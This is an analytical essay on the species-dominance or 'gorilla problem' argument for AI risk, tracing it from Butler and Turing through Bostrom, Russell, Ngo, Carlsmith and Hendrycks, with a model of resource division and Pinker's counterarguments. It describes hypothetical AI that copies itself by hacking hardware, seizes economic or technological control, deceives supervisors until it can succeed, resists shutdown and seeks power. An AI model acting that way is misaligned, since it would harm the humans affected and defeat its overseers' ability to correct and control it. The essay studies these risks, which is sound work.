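# The species-dominance argument for AI risk, and whether any intelligent species would fear its own artifacts

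## What the argument claims and where it came from

The species-dominance argument is that a species that builds something much more capable than itself comes to depend on that thing's goals. If those goals conflict with the makers' own, the makers may be ignored or overpowered, even if neither side is aggressive.

In the actual case, the makers are humans and the thing they make is artificial intelligence (AI). The usual comparison is with gorillas, whose survival now depends mostly on what humans decide to do about forests and poaching. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki entry from a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that humans control the world, and have driven other animals extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. AI will surpass humans in those abilities, the argument continues, so humans will lose control of the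 future, and most of what would have made it worth having will be lost too. The entry quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Carlsmith adds that the logic is far from airtight, and he is right, because this version offers very little reasoning to connect a fact about animals to a forecast about machines.

### Three questions that people run together

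Whether the makers' position is risky depends on the gap in power between them and what they made. A dog with a kind owner may be in no trouble, but the owner still decides whether it eats tomorrow. A weaker party's future can depend on a stronger party's aims for a long time without harm. The risk is that those aims change, or were never what the weaker party supposed.

Versions of the argument differ on whether that risk depends on the machine's temperament, meaning built-in dispositions such as aggression, fear or a desire for rank. A farmer who clears forest for cropland may have no ill will toward the gorillas living there. The Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk organisation, dismissed as science fiction the idea of robots that resent their low status as a primate might. It thought the danger came from indifference, because humans need scarce resources to survive and a machine may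 have other uses for them. In a less careful version, reproduced by AI Impacts, OpenAI's head Sam Altman predicted conflict between two species that both want to be the dominant one on the planet. Wanting to be dominant seems to be a desire for rank, so Altman's version needs an assumption about temperament that the Singularity Institute's does not.

Whether any intelligent species would see the danger is a separate question, and it is mostly about the makers' minds rather than the machine. Engineers descended from octopuses, solitary animals with no troop to lead and no rank to lose, might or might not worry about what they were building. Their reaction would be limited evidence about whether the machine was dangerous, because a fear's accuracy doesn't depend on how many lineages share it. Many primates fear snakes for reasons of ancestry, for example, and some snakes are still venomous.

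### The terms

An *artifact* is anything that someone makes on purpose, such as a watch or a chess program. An *agent* is anything that chooses its actions based on their likely results. Unlike a watch, a chess program is an agent within the game, because it picks moves that make a win more likely. An agent's *aim* is the outcome it steers towards, whether or not it feels anything. A self-driving car's aim, for example, is to reach the address its passenger enters.

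*Capability* is how well an agent can achieve its aims across many kinds of task. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) defines intelligence in much the same way, as the extent to which we can expect an agent's actions to achieve its objectives. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human, but it has little capability in this sense because it can do nothing else. The definition leaves open what the agent's objectives are, so capability and aims need separate words.

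An agent is *misaligned* if its aims conflict with what its makers want. Russell's example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its makers set it to maximise clicks, and one way to get more clicks is to change users so that their tastes are easier to predict, which nobody asked for. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal, as a traveller seeks money for the fare. Russell describes the instrumental goal that matters most for this argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), a magazine article adapted from the book. He argues that a machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it will fail at its task once it is off.

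*Superintelligence* is capability far above the human level across nearly every kind of task. The program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go, but it does not qualify because it could play nothing else. A machine that negotiated better than the best diplomats and designed better computers than the best engineers would be a much stronger candidate.

### Why "species" is a figure of speech

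Biologists generally count animals as one species when they share a line of descent and can breed with one another. AI systems do neither. A company can train two systems from scratch on different data, or run ten thousand copies of one, and its systems share no ancestry with a rival's. AI systems also need not be on the same side. One bank's trading program competes with another's, and each may serve its owner well.

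Careful writers signal that "species" is a figure of speech. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), for example, puts the word in quotation marks in *AGI safety from first principles*. He also expects much to depend on how large numbers of separate AI systems interact, since they can copy themselves and learn from one another. Others take the term almost literally. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Campanella (2024) imagines AI departing from the human patterns in its training and building its own culture, at which point people would be dealing with a second highly intelligent species.

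The species metaphor can mislead because species compete for territory, and a reader who hears of "a new dominant species" easily assumes a will to dominate that nobody has argued for. The argument requires only that the machines be far more capable than their makers and have aims their makers do not share. Divisions among the machines would not obviously protect humans, either. Humans are divided into rival states and companies, and that rivalry has given gorillas no say in their own future.

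There is also a mismatch on the makers' side, because no one drew up a specification for humans. Ngo grants that the evolution of human intelligence and the development of AI are not fully analogous, but relies on the comparison because humans are the best available example of general intelligence. Russell instead compares AI to an alien civilisation that gives notice it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. He points out that this comparison fails in one respect, since people have some say over AI and would have none over the aliens. How much say people have over AI is a large part of the dispute.

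### From Butler to Ngo

The idea is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years in print, to the machinery of the steam age. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had developed, and that people were daily giving them more power to regulate themselves. That power, he thought, would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, and he predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

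Butler's machines rule over people, though they feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition and live in perpetual calm. He expects them to treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines, at least until they can reproduce without help. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people can no longer manage this, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, since a footnote treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ. Even if he was joking, he described machines ruling without aggression and a peace based on mutual need. He also saw that people could become irreversibly dependent on machines without any conflict.

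He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator quotes at length from *The Book of Machines*, a treatise on why the people of Erewhon gave up their machines and stopped them from evolving.

In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing mentioned *Erewhon* and said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Butler had relied on the general drift of progress, but Turing gave reasons specific to thinking machines: they would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and once the method worked at all, they would soon surpass human abilities. In a BBC broadcast that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he raised the remedy most people think of first, turning off the power at strategic moments. It gave him little comfort, because even then people "should, as a species, feel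 greatly humbled". He compared the prospect to the pig or the rat overtaking humanity, which troubles nobody because it would take millions of years, whereas he thought machines might do it within a thousand. Scholars still disagree about how far he was warning his listeners and how far he was teasing them.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, observed that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that progress would then explode. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the idea famous. It opened by claiming that human survival depends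 on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Its best-known passage, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, defines this as a machine that can far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that is the source of most later writers' worries.

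The AI researcher Hugo de Garis made the word "species" central to the argument. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) forecast that within two human generations researchers would know how to build brainlike "artilects", short for artificial intellects. Global politics in the twenty-first century would then revolve around the question of who or what should be the dominant species on the planet. He called for a world conference on the matter. De Garis treated the outcome as something for people to decide, and possibly to fight over, whereas Turing had described it as something that would happen to them. In *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis called this the "species dominance" debate, worried about humans becoming the "Number 2 species", and predicted that rival camps would go to war over whether to build the machines. Part of his forecast relied on computers that would store one bit on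 a single atom by about 2020. Those computers did not arrive, but the question of species dominance does not depend on them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the question back into an argument. He attributed human dominance to cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. This claim is about dependence and does not assume that the machine is hostile. Bostrom also noted that the makers have the advantage of moving first.

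In a TED talk the following year, Bostrom returned to the off switch that Turing had doubted. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them; a superintelligent agent would be better at that than humans are. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) reports that Bostrom drew on polls of researchers to suggest that superintelligence might arrive by 2040 or 2050, much sooner than the thousand years Turing had mentioned.

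A reviewer of Bostrom's book for *The Economist* wrote that the implications of "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth" deserved hard thinking, an understatement that Russell quotes with some amusement. Russell gave the argument its most familiar name, the gorilla problem. In the definition that AI Impacts takes from *Human Compatible*, the problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. In Russell's telling, about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. His gorillas represent makers as well as a weaker species, which brings the comparison closer to the case of AI. The problem also covers more than survival, because Russell would count it as a failure if people lived on in comfort under the management of machines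 but lost their autonomy. Butler, who may not have been serious, had described the same arrangement as an improvement on humanity's wild state.

Ngo found the argument plausible but thought the usual statement of it rested on vague concepts and intuitions. He restated it as four premises, which a critic can deny one at a time. He also made the conclusion probabilistic, arguing that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that AI systems will gain control of humanity's future.

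This history counts against the suggestion that the whole worry began with angry robots. Butler's machines are serene, and the fate of Bostrom's gorillas depends on human plans, even if humans bear them no spite. A critic can answer that words like "supremacy" and "docile" still imply a concern with rank, and the reply has some force. The history is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because these writers read one another. Turing cited Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Russell quotes both Turing and Bostrom, so the seven statements of the idea are far from seven independent discoveries. All seven writers were also human, so the history doesn't show whether another intelligent species would fear its own artifacts.

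### Four positions

Defenders of the structural case hold that a large gap in capability endangers the weaker party whatever the stronger one's temperament, because almost any aim can give a capable agent reasons to take control of things the weaker party needs. The projection objection is that people who fear a machine takeover wrongly assume that intelligence itself brings the drives of an evolved primate. The design objection is that makers are in a far better position than gorillas because they can choose the aims of what they build. The coexistence view is that trade, law or mutual need can keep the peace between very unequal parties. Butler similarly supposed that the machines would look after the people who repaired them.

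## The case that being outmatched is dangerous whatever the machine's temperament

Russell describes gorillas as a species with "no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He returned to the example in The Diary Of CEO's podcast interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) asked how humans could keep power forever over systems more intelligent than themselves, if power comes from intelligence. "Obviously, we can't," he answered. He then asked instead what problem people could set a machine so that they would be happy with the result however well the machine solved it. If people would lose a contest of strength with the machine, their safety has to come from what it is trying to do.

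One objection is that a machine might be better than humans at some things and worse at others. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, but their survival still depends on humans. A machine could likewise be worse than people at many things and still outmatch them if it were better at the things that decide who controls land, energy and weapons.

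### Ngo's four premises

Russell's short version doesn't explain why a machine would pursue anything on a large scale. Ngo tries to. The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* restates his four premises with reasons:

1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and because some goals will grow in scope as the AIs generalise from their training.
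3. Those goals will by default conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future, through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo is most confident in premise 1, then 4, then 3, then 2, in each case supposing that the earlier premises hold. He has fewer doubts about a takeover than about whether training will produce AIs with large-scale goals, because when he considers the takeover he is already assuming superintelligent agents whose large-scale goals conflict with human ones, and not much more has to go wrong.

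He also worries that his arguments about goals rely too heavily on anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to other things. Humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence, he notes, and a machine might have the intelligence without the drive. He doubts anyone can avoid this problem, because predicting what an intelligent system will do involves thinking about what motivates it.

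The structural case does not depend on the machine having anger, fear or love of rank, but it does depend on persistence, which is a weak point. A system that answers one question and then stops, with no interest in what happens next, could be far more capable than its makers and still leave them in charge.

### From greater capability to control

As *AGI safety from first principles* warns, a large advantage in capability does not by itself put anyone in control of the world. Scientific knowledge makes modern people much more capable than their stone-age ancestors, yet Ngo very much doubts that one modern human, sent back with only that knowledge, could take over the stone-age world. The visitor could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, would be vulnerable to accidents, and would have almost no infrastructure.

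Most of those limits don't apply to software. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one probably has enough to run many copies. Ngo expects that a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could make thousands of copies of itself by buying or hacking the necessary hardware. He says the term "second species" would then fit better than talk of a single machine.

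He describes two ways AIs might gain control. In one, which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AIs gain influence inside the existing economy as people give them companies and institutions to run, or as the AIs take these over. Eventually people could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and the AIs would no longer have a reason to obey human laws. Large corporations already gain power while pursuing goals that most people dislike, but because humans staff them, they face some pressure to respect human values. A company made up entirely of AIs would lack that pressure.

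In the other route, which Ngo takes from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single system makes technological breakthroughs largely outside the wider economy and uses them to seize control. Writers have suggested it could do this through nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking. Ngo admits that this route is hard to describe in detail because the technologies don't exist yet. He also grants that taking over the world is very hard and that powerful people usually act when they see their position weakening.

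Ngo thinks that whether people stay in control depends on four factors. One is the speed of AI development, especially the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. That speed, he argues, depends largely on whether a given increase in an AI's intelligence improves the best successor it can design by more or less than the same amount. For illustration, if each gain leads to another 0.8 times as large, the gains add up to five times the first, and progress levels off. If each gain leads to another 1.2 times as large, the tenth is already about five times the first, and growth continues until something else limits it.

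Yudkowsky expects the faster pattern, because humans have never been able to use science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do something equivalent. Ngo finds this a strong argument that progress will eventually speed up a great deal, but he is much less sure when. Competition between developers leaves few easy leaps to discover, the supply of computing power grows fairly smoothly, and most technologies have improved gradually. These points are compatible with steady acceleration and count mainly against a sudden jump from harmless systems to an unstoppable one.

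The second factor is transparency, or how well people can understand and predict what a system is doing. If they could see that it was planning treachery, they could shut it down first. Researchers can read every connection in an artificial neural network and change it to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. They can also compare a system with its earlier versions. If AIs slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, people will have good reason to distrust the next generation. But Ngo points out that a system might not realise treachery is possible until it is also clever enough to realise that it would not work yet. The system would then behave well until it expected to succeed, without giving any warning in its behaviour.

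The danger also depends on how AI systems are deployed. Developers could run advanced systems on secure hardware and allow them only certain actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thinks that this would be significantly safer but that a competitive market makes it less likely. In 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, he thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AI assistant on their phone.

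The remaining factor is political and economic coordination. Ngo does not expect much of it by default, because governments have dealt poorly with global warming even though it is well documented and worsens slowly. He thinks agreement would be far easier if AI passed human level over decades rather than weeks, and easier still if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would plainly be catastrophic in stronger ones. A commenter on his essay was more pessimistic, predicting that people would enlist AIs as allies against other people and remove safeguards to strike first.

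None of the four factors concerns the machine's temperament. Three depend largely on human choices, and the fourth, speed, depends partly on how hard companies and governments push. The structural case is therefore less fatalistic than the gorilla comparison suggests.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Ngo's premises say little about why anyone would release a dangerous system. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes that part of the argument. He claims that by 2070:

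1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and will understand what they could gain from power over humans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
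4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and will together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes the ones before it are true, so anyone can assign a probability to each and multiply them. Carlsmith did so in April 2021 and got about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are best read as a record of his views at the time. He chose the date 2070 to remind himself and his readers that they might live to see whether he was right, not to forecast when the systems would arrive.

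Small changes in confidence at every step can double or halve such an estimate. Six probabilities that average about 61% multiply to 5%, and six that average about 68% multiply to 10%. Carlsmith says his main hope is to lay out the premises so that people can argue about them productively, and the premises are much more useful for that than the combined probability.

Carlsmith's argument also distinguishes this danger from an ordinary accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a strategic agent with the wrong objective may actively work against attempts to contain it. Carlsmith calls this relationship adversarial, a word that need not imply hostility. A chess program works against every plan its opponent makes without having any feelings about the opponent.

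He is cautious about the animal comparison. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he observes, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Like Russell, he adds that people can influence how AI turns out. He still thinks that creating agents far more intelligent than humans would be "playing with fire", because humans have already shown how thoroughly intelligent agents can remake an environment to suit their objectives.

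### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), conclude much more confidently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses the preferences a system ends up with. Training rewards useful behaviour, but many different sets of preferences could produce that behaviour, and very few of them would lead a superintelligence to keep humans alive and well. Otherwise, they argue, it would have other uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and people would lose if they resisted. They call for an international halt.

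Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Ngo and Carlsmith mainly in being surer that the machine's aims will be wrong and that it will win. Ngo treats misaligned goals as a default that people might avoid, and thinks the outcome depends partly on deployment and politics. Yudkowsky and Soares think a large enough gap in capability makes such details unimportant. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, much as anyone can predict that a novice will lose to a chess champion without predicting the moves.

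That is a fair reply to people who demand a detailed story of how the takeover would happen, but it does less to show that the contest will take place. The novice and the champion have agreed to play a game that only one of them can win. Whether humans and a superintelligence would be in the same position depends on the superintelligence's aims. The book's near-certain conclusion therefore depends heavily on its claims about training, which are more open to dispute than the claim that a much stronger opponent wins.

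### Dependence and harm

These versions share enough structure to combine into one argument:

1. The makers build an agent, or a population of agents, far more capable than they are at the activities through which they control their world.
2. They let it act widely enough that they can no longer overrule it.
3. So the makers' future depends on what it aims at.
4. Its aims give little or no weight to what the makers need.
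5. It can achieve those aims better by using things that the makers need, or by stopping the makers from interfering.
6. So it does one or both, and the makers suffer lasting harm.

The makers become dependent on the agent at step 3, and none of the earlier steps concern the agent's aims. The makers may be in no trouble at this stage, like the dog with a kind owner.

Machines could outmatch humans without having a deeper kind of intelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that automating current human capabilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. A company with a million copies of one good engineer, all working through the night and sharing what they learn, could outmatch its rivals even if no copy had an idea that a human engineer couldn't have.

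Ngo's warning about the stone age applies to step 2. Without that step, a brilliant system in a locked room would satisfy step 1 but control nothing. Carlsmith's premise about incentives helps explain why makers would take step 2 anyway. The system would be useful and would look safe enough.

Harm depends on step 4, which no amount of capability can establish. Carlsmith elsewhere reduces the second species argument to a single premise, that such AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." The premise is a good reason to be afraid, since depending on a stranger is frightening, but it doesn't justify predicting disaster, because the stranger may turn out to be harmless.

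Russell expects step 4 because people are bad at saying what they want. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly in the real world. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective gives no weight to whatever its makers left out. The disaster that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes also requires the system to resist being shut down or given a new goal. If it accepted correction, people could repair a bad objective after noticing the damage, and their dependence would be temporary.

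Disputes about existential risk from AI seem to be mostly about whether events like these will happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82%. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and from beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the percentages depend on how language models classified the arguments. Still, the finding suggests that evidence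 about steps 2, 4 and 5 could change some minds, or at least help people who are undecided.

### Being ignored and being overpowered

The makers could be harmed in two ways. First, a stronger party may *ignore* a weaker one, using something the weaker party needs without considering those needs. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. They didn't intend to harm the fish, but most of the native species disappeared from the sea as it shrank and grew saltier.

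A stronger party *overpowers* a weaker one when it removes the weaker party as an obstacle. Ranchers and government hunters killed nearly all the wolves in the western United States because wolves ate livestock. Some of them hated wolves, but hunters who wanted only the bounty would have had the same effect.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes Russell's view that money, computing power and knowledge help with almost any objective, and that a machine's acquisition of them "will continue without limit". If so, the machine would eventually take land, water or electricity that people need, and harm them by ignoring that need. The argument doesn't require unlimited acquisition, since the harm begins as soon as the machine takes enough to leave people short. It is also doubtful that every objective would lead to unlimited acquisition, and researchers have tried to prove theorems about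 when an agent's goals lead it to seek power.

In his 2024 talk, Russell gives an example of a machine overpowering humans. A machine with the objective of preventing climate change might eliminate humans because they cause it. It might also disable people who were about to switch it off.

The difference affects what the makers can do to protect themselves. An agent has a reason to overpower them only while they can still get in its way, so makers too weak to interfere are safe from attack, but they can still be harmed by an agent that ignores them. Soviet irrigation for cotton shrank the Aral Sea and killed most of its fish, though the fish were no threat to the crop. As the gap in capability widens, the makers may have less reason to fear an attack and more reason to fear that the machine will use up what they live on, which they could not prevent by staying out of its way.

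An AI could also know exactly what its makers need and give it no weight. Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Werner Herzog, who made a film about Treadwell, saw no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only a half-bored interest in food. Carlsmith expects one important difference between the bears and advanced AIs, which is that the AIs will understand people extremely well.

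### A model of dividing resources

A simple model shows how much depends on that weight. Suppose a stronger party divides one unit of resources between itself and its makers, keeping a share x and leaving them 1 − x. It gives the makers' share a weight w, where w = 1 means it values their share as much as its own and w = 0 means not at all. Russell describes altruism similarly, as placing substantial weight on the well-being of others.

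The result depends on how quickly the stronger party loses interest in having more. People usually do lose interest. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a guaranteed ten million. They said around 50%, although a 1% chance would match the guaranteed sum on average. Economists call this diminishing returns and often represent it with the natural logarithm (ln), which rises steeply at first and then more slowly. On that scale, going from 1% of the resources to 2% is worth as much as going from 40% to 80%.

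With diminishing returns of this kind, the stronger party chooses x to maximise

ln x + w ln(1 − x).

The machine keeps taking resources until a little more for itself is worth as much as what the makers lose, weighted by w. If x is the machine's share, it stops when 1/x = w/(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(1 + w) and leaves the makers w/(1 + w). If w is 0.01, they get about 1% of the resources. If w is 0, they get nothing. A negative w would represent spite, but the makers can be left destitute without any hostility from the machine.

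Now suppose that the stronger party never loses interest in having more. A machine that counts paper clips, to take a standard example, values the billionth clip as much as the first. It maximises

x + w(1 − x), which equals w + (1 − w)x.

Whenever w is below 1, this total rises as x increases, so the machine keeps everything. Even at w = 0.99 the makers get nothing, because the machine values each unit of resources it keeps slightly more than each unit it gives them.

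In these cases, the makers get either nothing or roughly w. They can get more if the stronger party loses interest faster, as its share grows, than the logarithm implies. For example, if it values a share x at −1/x, the makers receive √w/(1 + √w). The table gives their share under each assumption.

| Weight on the makers' share (w) | No diminishing returns | Logarithmic returns | Faster diminishing returns (−1/x) |
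|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 9.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

A little concern for the makers can therefore help them a lot or not at all, depending on what else the machine wants. With logarithmic returns, a share of zero is infinitely bad, so a machine that gives the makers any positive weight will leave them something. That may still be too little. If they needed 5% of the resources to survive, they would die out unless such a machine gave them a weight of at least 0.053.

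The total amount of resources to be divided also matters. If the makers received only 1% of the Earth's farmland, they would face famine. But 1% of the Sun's output would be more than twenty million times the sunlight that now falls on the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of that output.

The model also assumes a single stronger party with fixed aims, but rival machines might divide things differently. It treats the total as the same however the stronger party divides it, so it leaves out anything the makers could add by working or trading.

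Above all, the model assumes that the stronger party can impose any division it likes without loss to itself. If the makers could keep 20% by resisting, and the stronger party would lose something in a fight, it would do better to leave them 20% than to fight, even at w = 0. The makers' 20% would then be safe without any goodwill from the machine, for as long as they could still resist.

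## The case that the fear projects primate aggression onto machines

A machine would take everything it can only if it wanted things, and the projection objection is about where those wants would come from. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker accused people who fear a takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence.

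### Being clever and wanting something

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself is not part of it. A burglar and a locksmith may know the same things about locks but use that knowledge for different goals. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker explains goals in mechanical terms, saying that a system has a purpose if it acts to close the gap between the current state of things and a goal state. A thermostat does this with temperature. A better sensor and a faster processor would help it hold a room closer to a setting of 20 degrees, but they would not change the setting.

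In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker argues that people associate intelligence with a desire to dominate because the most intelligent species they know is their own, which came from natural selection, a competitive process. Ancestors who outwitted their rivals and gathered resources left more descendants, so human brains combine reasoning with a desire to do those things. He compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize people's cattle. Engineers gave jets the ability to fly without giving them an eagle's appetite. He argues that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, ingenious creatures who barbecue themselves for people to eat.

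In 2018 Pinker wrote that he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, but several large companies now openly pursue that goal. He also denied that intelligence is a single all-purpose power. His argument about motives doesn't depend on either claim.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun develop the evolutionary argument further in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They treat intelligence as an adaptation like horns or claws. Horns help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. That urge comes from instincts for survival and reproduction, which natural selection built into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and without one they have no impulse to dominate. Zador and LeCun conclude that intelligence and survival are "decoupled"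 in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

They add that the people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but if ambition came with intelligence, one would expect mathematicians to seek power more often than they do. They also speculate that a species descended from elephants or orangutans might not connect intelligence with dominance at all.

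In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) similarly argued that because humans evolved with certain problems to solve, "our imaginations project primate dominance dramas onto AIs". He compared AI systems to Buddhas, brilliant teachers who contemplate the world without desire. But he was describing the systems of 2015, which had only trivial motivations and could take only a few kinds of action, such as running a refinery or turning a furnace on and off. Tooby thought people could make AIs more like animals, which are motivated and can act on what they want, but "that would be insane". Developers have since built AI agents that pursue a task over many steps and act on other computer systems, so his reassurance applies to fewer systems than it did in 2015.

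A more recent version of the objection accepts that AI undergoes selection, but for different traits. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which makes them submissive or even sycophantic. On this view, the more likely danger is a chatbot that worsens a user's delusion by agreeing with it.

### Which arguments this defeats

The objection defeats any argument that infers a wish to rule from intelligence alone. One such argument is that humans are cleverer than other animals and subjugated them, so machines cleverer than humans will want to subjugate humans. This leaves out why humans wanted to subjugate other animals, though cleverness may explain how they managed it. Altman's prediction of a conflict over dominance has the same gap, since intelligence alone would not give a machine a desire for rank.

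The objection does not refute the arguments that almost any goal, even a modest one, gives a machine a reason to keep control of what it needs.

Many people who fear AI already accept Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation. Russell, for example, worries because a very intelligent machine could have the wrong objectives. The separation removes one reason to expect hostility from a clever machine, but it also removes any reason to expect kindness. Pinker writes that a designed system could "just as easily" think like a shmoo, but his argument doesn't show how easy that would be, which depends on how the machine gets its goals. Zador and LeCun assume that people will set those goals. The design objection is that people may not be able to do so reliably.

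The claim that AI skipped evolution needs a qualification, because developers train language models on vast amounts of writing by humans, who did evolve. In much of that writing, people scheme, plead for their lives and dream of power. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), accepts that this affects what the models write. He observes that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI might say, just as it will declare its undying love in a romance. He takes this as a reason not to treat such output as real deception. That is reassuring as long as the model only writes, but a model that also controls a bank account can empty it while imitating a thief.

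One can also accept the projection objection in full and still expect humans to lose control. *Instrumental succession* calls much speculation about AI "anthropomorphically biased" and notes that humans evolved while machines are engineered, but its subject is the gradual transfer of agency from humans to AI.

### How selection might supply the missing drives

Pinker, Zador and LeCun all trace the desire to dominate to natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, agrees with them about that and denies that AI has escaped the process. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of the conditions mentions genes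 or living things. Hendrycks's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents will vary, because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different jobs and place different limits on them.
2. Each generation will resemble the last, because developers copy, modify or imitate earlier systems. Even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
3. Some agents will spread faster than others, because they make more money or win more battles.
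4. So natural selection will act on AI agents, and whatever traits help them spread will become more common.
5. Under commercial and military competition, those traits will include deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding being switched off.
6. So the most influential agents will tend to be selfish, even if most developers would have preferred otherwise.

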